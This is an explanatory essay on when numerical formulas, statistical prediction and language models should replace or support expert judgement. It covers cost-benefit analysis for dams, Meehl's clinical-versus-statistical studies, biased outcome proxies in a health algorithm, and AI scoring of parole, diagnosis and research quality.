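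Espeland studied the Orme Dam, which the Bureau of Reclamation planned to build in Arizona and which would have flooded much of the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. Many residents regarded the land as part of who they were and objected to putting any price on it. No dollar figure could have represented that objection, because pricing the land implies that enough money would make up for its loss. Refusing to price the land still left the government to decide whether to build the dam, and it gave up the plan in 1981.

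### Where judgement remains

A metric moves judgement from the person who sees a case to the people who design the formula beforehand. These designers have to make at least four choices.

| Choice | In an essay score | In a cost-benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Whether rare words stand for good diction | Whether farm income stands for the value of irrigation |
| Data | Whose graded essays to learn from | Which shippers to ask about future freight |
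| Weights | How much grammar counts against argument | How much a benefit in 30 years counts today |
| Cut-off | The lowest score that passes | The ratio a project must exceed |

A small change in the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose one student gets 9 for grammar and 5 for argument, another gets 5 and 8, and the pass mark is 6.7. If both qualities count equally, the first student passes with 7.0 and the second fails with 6.5. If argument counts for 60%, the first fails with 6.6 and the second passes with 6.8. Each formula gives the same result no matter who applies it. Accuracy may not settle which formula to use, since two models can be equally accurate overall and still score the same person differently.

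Analysts make a similar choice in cost-benefit analysis when they set the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of future benefits. A dam might cost $100 million now and bring benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. At a rate of 3%, those benefits are worth about $129 million today, so the benefit-cost ratio is 1.29 and the project passes. At 7%, they are worth about $69 million and the project does not pass.

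According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, the assumptions behind the Corps' analyses are central to decisions about federal water projects. Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't necessarily settle disputes. The Cato Institute describes a long dispute over flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin, where the analysis failed to break the deadlock and even contributed to it.

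### Explaining oneself to outsiders

Having to justify decisions to outsiders can also change how experts make them. Nguyen points out in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts often have good reasons that outsiders cannot assess. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby needs urgent help, from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact that is hard to put into words. Experts who must justify their actions to people without their training come under pressure to offer reasons those people can follow. Nguyen argues that this pressure distorts both what experts say and what they do.

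The philosopher Onora O'Neill had made a milder version of the argument, in which experts act as before and invent reasons for the public. Nguyen thinks experts may also change how they act. Early in the history of the National Endowment for the Arts, a US funding agency, critics in Congress complained that the plays it supported had done poorly at the box office. Ticket receipts were public, so the agency could not invent better ones. It could have considered only plays likely to sell reasonably well, then picked the best on artistic grounds. Or it could have picked plays because they would sell, in which case its knowledge of theatre would hardly have mattered. Experts may start choosing by the number in this way for money or promotion, or because they come to care about the number itself, as many administrators did with law school rankings.

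A measure can also build in one way of solving a problem. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on trafficking reports in which the US State Department judged countries by arrests and convictions. A country that reduced sex trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and the department would count this as failure.

Nguyen shows that openness has a drawback, but how serious it is depends on whether the reasons experts cannot explain are good ones. Nguyen accepts that judgements outsiders cannot follow may conceal bias and corruption as well as expertise. But outsiders can sometimes test experts without following their reasoning. They can check later whether the babies were ill, for example, without the paediatrician's explanation. Nguyen allows for such tests where success is easy to see, as with a bridge that stays up, but doubts that they exist for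 art or for much of education. In those fields outsiders have to trust someone's judgement of the results.

The history of the Corps fits this argument less well than Nguyen suggests. Nguyen says members of Congress accused the Corps of favouritism and trusted numbers because they could not assess the engineers' richer judgements. Porter's 1996 article describes committees that asked few hard questions, and opponents who knew a great deal about electricity, freight and water. Those opponents wanted more detailed reasons rather than simpler ones, and if they were right about daily electricity use, they had found a real mistake. Nguyen considers scrutiny by the public more intrusive than scrutiny by other experts, but the Corps seems to have faced a good deal of expert scrutiny.

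### The case for rules

Porter himself defends rules in some settings. In an interview in *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss what happens when officials set rules aside. Porter's example is a welfare system in which a few people decide who gets benefits by their own sense of need. They may respond mainly to the suffering of people close to them. Such a system is especially bad for anyone others see as different, even if the officials mean no harm.

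Taxation is perhaps the clearest case. If a government just asked people to contribute their fair share, many would find reasons why their share was small. If it let experts set each bill individually, taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Porter grants that experts might do better than rules, but finds such a system almost unimaginable.

Discretion has also failed repeatedly. The insurance scandals happened under the system of private judgement that the actuaries wanted to keep. Ravetz sees the same closed style of British regulation in the "mad cow" epidemic, when the government failed to create a database of affected cattle and herds. Even The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), which criticises the demand for measurable performance, concedes that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on experience and expertise.

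Numbers can also replace something worse than expert judgement, such as the judgement of people who rule by birth. The nineteenth-century French social researcher Frédéric Le Play argued that states with a hereditary aristocracy did not really need statistics, because aristocrats grew up learning to govern. He thought statistics were a poor substitute for that understanding, though people outside the aristocracy might have preferred them.

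Outside scrutiny of experts is easier to justify when a decision needs some expertise they lack. Nguyen gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. Its developers had to choose whether to use data on social and economic status, which would make the predictions more accurate but could lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Machine learning specialists have no special knowledge of which option is fairer.

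A rule probably protects best against favouritism when its designers do not know whom it will help. A welfare formula that officials set before anyone applies comes fairly close to this. On the Kings River, however, both agencies could work out which method would win them the dam.

### What archives can show about causes

Porter's explanation rests on historical documents such as testimony and official reports, which are good evidence of the order of events. The Corps spelled out its methods mainly after opponents had attacked them, which would be odd if it had adopted them simply because engineers like numbers. Comparisons between professions also support his explanation. British actuaries, French engineers and American accountants all faced demands for fixed rules, and the accountants, whom Porter considers a relatively weak profession, gave in.

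But these groups also differed in country, period and kind of work. The 1936 act came with a huge increase in spending, and the larger programme might have needed standard methods even if everyone had trusted the Corps. A handful of cases cannot show how often distrusted professions escape strict rules, or how often trusted ones adopt them for convenience.

The idea of a weak profession may also be circular. In his 1996 article, Porter suggests defining an elite as those entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, and he treats the accountants' deference to routine as a sign that they were not an elite. By that definition, elites always keep their discretion, whatever the history. A fair test needs separate evidence of a profession's strength, such as the French engineers' position in the state before anyone challenged their judgement.

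The reason a profession adopted a number also doesn't show whether the number was any good. Surfing Complexity reads Porter as showing that quantitative methods spread because of distrust, not because they gave better results. They may still have given better results. Finding out would require comparing decisions made with and without the rule, and there is no record of which dams the Corps would have built if Congress had kept trusting it.

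## Comparisons of formulas and experts on accuracy

In fields with many similar cases and clear outcomes, researchers can compare formulas and experts by having both predict the same outcomes and counting how often each is right. They have done this for almost a century, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate as the experts.

### Predicting parole in Illinois

The earliest comparison of formulas and experts known to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, is a 1928 study of men on parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, offence and earlier convictions, and gave him one point for each favourable fact. The total separated the extremes well. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word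 on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men. Recht compares two of these psychiatrists with a rule that predicted success for anyone with at least ten favourable facts.

| Who predicted | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
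|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The count did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could call a man uncertain. If they did so mainly in difficult cases, their accuracy percentages come from the easier ones.

Accounts of the study differ. Recht reports 1,000 men and two psychiatrists, but Grove and Meehl report 3,000 men and three psychiatrists. They attribute the smaller number to a mistake in Meehl's 1954 book, probably made because 1,000 men came from each of three prisons. They also say the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, a sum a clerk could do by hand roughly matched or beat trained psychiatrists who had access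 to the same 21 facts.

### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl drew a general question from scattered studies like this one. He asked whether a rule based on past rates or a specialist's informal judgement predicts better, given the same information and a short list of possible outcomes. Examples include predicting whether an applicant will pass law school or whether a patient will improve after shock therapy. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the answers in advance.

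Meehl's question concerns only how information is combined, not how it is gathered. A clinician may be the only person able to notice a patient's facial expression, but a formula can use the observation once someone has written it down. A fair test also has to guard against formulas that fit only the chance features of one sample, usually by trying them on cases that were not used to build them.

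In one early study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, several other tests, an eight-page form about the student's background and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were worse at predicting men's grades, for which the equation explained 8% more of the variation.

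In another study, Phyllis Wittman compared a scale with psychiatric staff at predicting how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale combined 30 items, with weights chosen by judgement from earlier research. It put about 81% of the patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45% for the staff. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the later ratings of who had improved, which would have helped the staff's result. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the scale still depended on expert observation, but it combined those observations better than the experts did.

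Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula had equalled or beaten the experts in all of them.

### Why crude formulas work

Adding up 21 facts with equal weights can compete with the judgement of a psychiatrist, even though the psychiatrist can consider how the facts fit together. The psychologist Robyn Dawes spent years explaining why. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, point out that the exact weights often matter little, provided each fact counts in the right direction.

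Whether a formula counts a fact for or against an applicant can matter much more than the exact weight it gives that fact. Suppose a college uses grades and test scores, puts both on the same scale, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between them. One formula counts them equally and another gives grades three times the weight. The results of the two formulas have a correlation of 0.96, so they put applicants in nearly the same order. But a formula that subtracted test scores from grades would have a correlation of zero with the equal-weight formula. Experts often supply the knowledge of which facts are favourable.

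Weights still matter somewhat. They can change the result for an applicant near the cut-off, and Grove and Meehl found that properly weighted formulas generally did better than simple sums.

The other part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. Researchers can take an expert's past judgements and work out which linear formula best imitates them. The expert's judgements then have three parts: what this formula reproduces, random variation, and a consistent remainder that might be intuition. According to Dawes and colleagues, studies have repeatedly found that only the first part is related to the outcome. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the standard equation:

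accuracy = G × Rₛ × Rₑ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes. Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes, Rₛ is how closely the expert's judgements match the formula that imitates them, and G is how well the two formulas agree. C is positive if the expert intuitively picks up something that the best linear formula leaves out.

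An expert with G = 0.9, Rₛ = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.5 and no useful intuition (C = 0) would have an accuracy of 0.36. The formula that imitates the expert would have an accuracy of G × Rₑ, or 0.45, because it applies the expert's policy without the random variation. The best formula would reach 0.5. If C were 0.2, the expert's accuracy would rise to about 0.46, slightly better than the imitation but still below the best formula.

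Kaufmann and Wittmann collected 35 studies of this kind and found that the imitations were, on average, more accurate than the people they imitated. The advantage varied a lot. The imitations did better by 0.17 when psychology graduate students forecast first-year grades, but worse by 0.08 when managers predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed. The researchers found no clear evidence that the result depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts or novices.

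In one study, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and gave each slide an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined the nine ratings had a modest one. The pathologists had evidently seen useful information on the slides but failed to carry it into their overall ratings. In another study, bank loan officers predicted which companies would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a statistical method.

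A formula can be more accurate than experts and still predict poorly. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, none of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with whether people failed on parole in the first year. A formula using three facts had a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Dawes and colleagues say that the best models in many of these fields reach only 0.3 or 0.4. Much of what happens to people depends on things no one can know when the prediction is made, such as which old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first few days out of prison.

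### Counting the studies

Grove and Meehl report on a review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, which included 617 separate comparisons. They called a result decisive only if the difference was at least about as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties.

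The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% in its abstract. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%, depending on the analysis. The 1996 counts come to 47% and 6%, the ends of those ranges that most favour formulas. Recht's summary gives similar percentages, 46% for formulas and less than 6% for experts, but describes the margin as about five percentage points. Quoting only the 1996 percentages or Recht's makes the experts' record look worse than the abstract does. Even at the other ends of the ranges, formulas did substantially better about twice as often as experts.

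A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of the 48 comparisons, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%.

Most of the studies in the larger review gave the experts all the information the formula used and more, and none gave the formula more than the experts. Even so, the experts did worse relative to the formula when the evidence included clinical interviews. Their training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common.

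If a formula is as accurate as the experts and much cheaper, an institution that has to pay for the decisions has a financial reason to choose it. But a count of studies doesn't show how accurate a formula will be in a particular clinic or court, and a badly built one could easily do worse than the experts there. Recht lists some common faults, including using too few or too many facts about each case, uninformative facts and missing data.

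### Why averages favour formulas

Recht argues that the formulas' success is unsurprising, because the way researchers compare predictions almost guarantees it. Suppose 100 people have identical records and 70 of them will succeed. Someone who has only the records cannot tell the 70 from the other 30, but will be right 70 times by predicting success for all 100.

Suppose 70 of 100 people will succeed, and a forecaster has no information that distinguishes them from the rest. If the forecaster predicts success for everyone, 70 predictions will be right. If the forecaster instead predicts success for a random 70 people and failure for the other 30, the predictions match the overall rate, but only about 58 will be right, 12 fewer than before. These are about 49 of the 70 predictions of success and about 9 of the 30 predictions of failure.

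The same reasoning applies to any way of scoring predictions by their average. Let q be the share of people with a given record who succeed, and p the prediction for all of them. If S(p, 1) is the score for that prediction when someone succeeds and S(p, 0) the score when someone fails, the group's average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best p therefore depends only on the success rate and the scoring method. One common method, the Brier score, treats the prediction as a probability and uses the square of its distance from the outcome, so that lower is better. The average is then

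q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, so the best forecast is the success rate. In the example, forecasting 0.7 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21, and forecasting certain success gives 0.30.

Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the method of evaluation determines the best procedure. That method can also determine the decision. Suppose that 30 of 100 prisoners would fail on parole and 70 would succeed, and that a parole board treats releasing someone who fails as five times as bad as holding someone who would have succeeded. Releasing everyone gives a total penalty of 30 × 5 = 150, and holding everyone gives 70, so the board should hold everyone, even though most would succeed. If it weights the two mistakes equally, it should release everyone. The change in weighting alone reverses the decision, since the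 board has learned nothing new about the prisoners.

The argument proves that nobody who has only the records can do better, on average, than someone who knows the true success rates, but a real formula may get those rates wrong. An experienced parole officer could estimate them better than a formula built from a few hundred old cases. The studies were still needed to find out how often that happens, and experts who knew the rates well could have matched the formulas every time.

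Rates also change. Recht warns that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Dawes and colleagues argue that designers can update a formula as results come in, while clinicians rarely check what became of their patients years later. Both points are reasonable, but the ability to update a formula helps patients only if someone uses it.

An older objection is that a rate describes a group, not a person. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill later answered a similar complaint from doctors by arguing that if every patient were unique in the relevant sense, doctors could not learn from their earlier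 patients either. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects statistics in favour of experience, since experience is also a record of past cases, but it doesn't show that a formula has grouped people by the right facts.

Recht's deeper worry is that a good average may not benefit the person facing a particular decision, who cares about that decision. A doctor or judge may also consider benefits that the evaluation leaves out. Accuracy studies cannot answer this objection, because they measure only what the researchers chose to score.

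### Broken legs and outside information

Meehl gave the best-known example of what a formula can miss. In it, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance close to zero.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice when a case is different, but he argued that someone should count how often they are right when they say so. He thought the institution should ignore their exceptions if these prove less accurate than the table's predictions.

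Suppose an expert interviews the 100 people with identical records and predicts failure for 20 and success for the rest. If 15 of those 20 fail, the expert makes 15 correct predictions in that group and about 65 among the other 80. The total of 80 is ten more than the formula gets by predicting success for everyone. But if the expert learns nothing useful from the interviews, only about six of the 20 will fail, and the total drops to 62. The expert beats the formula only if more than half of the 20 predictions of failure are correct.

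Recht's proof assumes that people with identical records must get identical predictions, so it does not rule out the first result. The interview in effect adds a new fact to the record. If the expert writes that fact down, a formula can use it too and could also reach 80.

In a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the examination may have revealed valid signs the system did not have. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive until they left hospital.

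Some useful observations cannot be included in a formula. Broken legs are easy to record, but there are thousands of other reasons to miss a film, and most are too rare for anyone to estimate their effect from past cases. In business forecasting, Blattberg and Hoch found that managers had information that their models lacked, and recommended giving equal weight to the model and the manager.

People may also see exceptions to a formula where there are none. In one experiment, researchers asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award and correctly told them that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than that, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. An earlier study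 of psychiatric diagnosis had found the same weakness in experts given a simple rule. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested this in only a few settings.

### When the outcome is itself a proxy

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcome as the truth. This can be misleading, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in a 2019 audit of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

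The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

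This algorithm would have counted as a success in a contest to predict costs. A doctor who ranked the same patients by how ill they were might have predicted costs less accurately but chosen more suitable patients for the programme. The fault lay in the choice of outcome. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, most of the disparity disappeared.

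Parole studies have a similar weakness. They are meant to predict crime but usually record arrests, convictions or returns to prison. Dawes and colleagues note that only a small minority of offences are recorded. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, a formula that includes where people live can predict arrests more accurately without predicting crime any better.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

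When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers have outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, so they cannot directly check a formula's predictions for the rest.

Bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly overcame this problem with records from New York City, where cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and used an algorithm to pick the riskiest of them to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The method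 assumes that lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting signs of danger that are missing from the records. If they are, the people they release are safer than others with similar records, and the algorithm's advantage may be overstated.

The Pennsylvania parole study had no such check. The parole board decided 743 cases, following the interviewer's recommendation in all but one and refusing parole in about 15%. The researchers could track only the people who were released. If the interviewers had correctly kept the most dangerous prisoners inside, their ratings might look useless when tested only on those who got out.

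Acting on a prediction can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. On a psychiatric ward, staff who expect a patient to become violent take precautions, and if these work, the prediction counts as a mistake.

Dawes and colleagues find such explanations unconvincing because critics have to invent a new one for each study, usually without evidence. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses all the research this way, but it is less persuasive for parole and bail, where the decisions themselves determine which outcomes are missing, and the experts' best decisions may be among those whose outcomes are never observed. The bankruptcy study avoids the problem because the loan officers' predictions did not affect which companies failed.

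### Language models on parole and diagnosis

Traditional formulas need facts in fixed categories, so they can use an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, only if the record has a place for it. A language model can use any fact mentioned in a transcript. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) had seven language models assess the risk of rearrest from transcripts of 113 parole hearings. They compared the results with those of a machine learning model trained on 4,000 cases, with 91 administrative facts about each. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the trained model, without any training for this task.

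The result suggests that hearings contain useful information that administrative records lack. But GPT-5 and the trained model used different information, so the comparison does not meet Meehl's condition. GPT-5 may have done better because of the information it had rather than how it combined that information. The test was small, and it compared GPT-5 with another model instead of the parole board. Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. A prisoner who received those reasons after being refused parole might work on the wrong things before the next hearing.

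Medical diagnosis goes beyond Meehl's conditions in another way, because the list of possible answers is very long and the doctor must decide what to find out. In October 2026, Microsoft reported a test of this kind of diagnosis in *Science* and in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system being tested chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and a separate language model revealed the findings step by step.

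Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinicians who revise their working diagnosis as results come in (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). The scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
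| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This gap is much larger than most of the older studies found, and it appeared on a kind of problem that Meehl left to clinicians. The journal cases exaggerate the system's advantage over ordinary medical care, because they are highly unusual and the physicians were generalists working alone, who in practice could send such patients to a specialist. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the system still did far better.

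The evaluation measured whether the final diagnosis was right, not whether patients would have recovered. No patient could complicate it by forgetting a symptom or refusing a test. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, raised a related concern about another study in *Science*. The study's press release referred to emergency room decisions, but the language model had only offered second opinions on diagnosis and had not managed any patients.

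Microsoft plans to test its system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The comparison will show how often the two agree, but when they disagree, the researchers will have to find out what was wrong with the patient to determine which assessment was right.

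## How closely automated scores match expert ratings

Researchers usually test automated scores for essays and research papers by comparing them with expert ratings of the same work. For most of this work, no later event shows whether it deserved a 3 or a 4, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a loan was repaid and a parole board learns whether a released prisoner reoffended. How closely the scores appear to match the ratings depends heavily on how researchers measure agreement.

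### Correlation, agreement and kappa

Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose experts give four papers scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a program gives them 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, even though the program rates the worst paper almost as highly as the best. Raw agreement, the share of papers on which both give the same score, is only 25%.

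Raw agreement can look high merely because one rating is very common. Suppose two examiners each pass 90% of candidates at random. They will both pass 81% of candidates (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two examiners grade the same 200 candidates and each fails 20. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 82% of cases. If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, and they have five failures in common, compared with the two expected by chance.

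In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to decide whether an AI system had completed each of 62 customer-service tasks, of which it had failed 52. The model was right 77% of the time with the best instructions they found. A rule that always answered "fail" was right 84% of the time, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.

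Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each rating is. If the two examiners each passed half of the candidates, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For the original examiners, its estimate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, which gives an AC1 of 0.82, compared with a kappa of 0.17. Both calculations are correct, so readers need to know which statistic each study used before comparing their results.

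### Citations and peer review

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics grade the research that universities submit. The results of the 2021 exercise direct about £14 billion of public funding over its lifetime, according to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025). Reading all that research is expensive, and funding bodies have repeatedly asked whether they could use a metric instead.

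*The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review led by James Wilsdon, compared citation counts and other metrics for individual papers with the grades panels gave them in the 2014 exercise. The metrics gave significantly different results from the panels, and the review concluded that they could not simply replace peer review.

A metric that is poor for grading a paper may still be good for grading a department. Suppose a metric's errors are random and have three times the variance of quality, so that its correlation with the quality of individual papers is 0.5. In a department with 100 papers, the errors mostly cancel out. If a fifth of the variation in quality lies between departments, the correlation between departments' average metrics and their average quality is about 0.93. The metric would then be a decent basis for dividing money between departments, which is the REF's main purpose, but a bad one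 for deciding whom to promote. This result depends on the errors being random. If people in one specialty cite each other less, a department that concentrates on it will have a low average no matter how many papers it submits.

Peer review isn't a stable standard either. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. They reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, a kappa of about 0.3, and each rejected roughly half of the papers the other had accepted. A metric that disagrees with one committee is therefore not necessarily wrong, because a second committee might disagree too. Funders are still trying to find out how common such disagreement is. *Data for Metascience successful research projects* (2025), from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, lists a project to map the consistency of peer review across disciplines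 and over time.

### Language models grading research

Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, reports that in most fields, language models' predictions of research quality correlate more strongly with expert judgements than citation-based indicators do. These correlations mainly show that the models rank papers in a similar order to experts. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) explains that the models tend to give most papers nearly the same score, so they often get the grade itself wrong.

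Correlations with expert ratings are similar whether a model gets the full text or only the title and abstract, and for ChatGPT the abstract gave higher correlations than the full text. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) concludes that the scores are "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations". An abstract contains some evidence of quality, such as the size of a trial, so a guess based on it can be fairly good. But an abstract can't show whether the researchers analysed their data properly, which a REF panel is supposed to consider.

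These correlations are hard to interpret because the REF does not publish grades for individual papers. Most large studies compare the model's score for each paper with the average grade of the department that submitted it. This can understate how well a model judges papers. With the numbers used above, where a fifth of the variation lies between departments, even a perfect scorer would have a correlation of only about 0.46 with the departmental averages. The comparison can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may respond to topics and methods typical of strong departments without being able to tell a strong paper from a weak one in the same department.

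You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, object to the whole aim of matching reviewers. Reviewers have little time, so they often judge a paper by signs such as small benchmark gains or technical-looking prose. You and colleagues model the correlation between a paper's review score and its true value as

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

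Here q is the probability that reviewers properly check a paper, and r is the variance of their errors when they don't, divided by the variance of true value. If r is 3, the correlation is 0.5 with no checking and 0.76 when q is one half. But 0.76 is too high for the situation described, in which reviewers check some papers fully and take the rest on trust. In that case 1 − q should not be squared, which gives a correlation of 0.63. The formula as written fits reviewers who half-check every paper.

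They conclude that AI should test claims, for example by checking whether a paper's code matches its text, rather than predict scores. More checking would raise the correlation in either version of the model. But they are too pessimistic about imitating reviewers. Formulas can outperform the experts they imitate, and an AI trained on thousands of reviews might likewise outperform a single reviewer, though it would keep any mistakes reviewers share.

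### Limits on research metrics

Two voluntary statements set the usual limits on metrics in research. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of editors and publishers began drafting in 2012, recommends that institutions not judge individual papers or researchers by journal-based metrics such as the impact factor. The impact factor is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. A few articles usually receive most of the citations, so the average is a poor guide to any one article. The broader Leiden Manifesto of 2015 has ten principles, which include using numbers to support expert judgement, not replace it, allowing for differences between fields, and letting the people under evaluation check the data and analysis.

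Thelwall points out that the manifesto does not mention language models, and proposes an extension to cover them. The principle about checking seems the hardest to satisfy. A researcher who suspects a mistake in a citation count can recount the citations, but has no comparable way to check why a model gave a paper a score of 2.9.

The UK government is now looking into new metrics of this kind. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) describes the unit as a small team spanning the science ministry and UKRI that applies the scientific method to how science is run. In October 2026 its co-head, Ben Steyn, published a plan for a "basket of indicators" that would use AI to measure qualities such as novelty, rigour and impact separately. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) reports that Steyn prefers this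 to having an off-the-shelf model review papers, which "risks abdicating responsibility and accountability". He also wants people to keep making the value judgements about research quality, and stresses that the unit is gathering evidence and has not committed anyone to using the indicators.

Separate indicators have an advantage over a single grade because people can see which one is failing and drop it. But anyone who uses them to rank papers still has to decide how much weight to give rigour relative to novelty. The unit is funding philosophers of science to consider who should set these weights, and whether automated assessment is less justified in the arts and humanities. It is also unclear what to test the indicators against. Replications could independently test rigour in some fields, but in most fields expert opinion is the only available standard.

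Others are warier. *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) quotes the information scientist Vincent Larivière, who advises people to "run away from single numbers all the time". According to Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), a Research England official warned in December that the social acceptability of AI tools in the next REF would be "a large challenge".

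### Language models judging medical answers

Like the REF, AI developers have far more text to assess than experts can rate, so many of them use a second language model as a judge. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this approach on 524 questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five AI models and local clinicians answered the questions. Six Rwandan clinicians and five language-model judges then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

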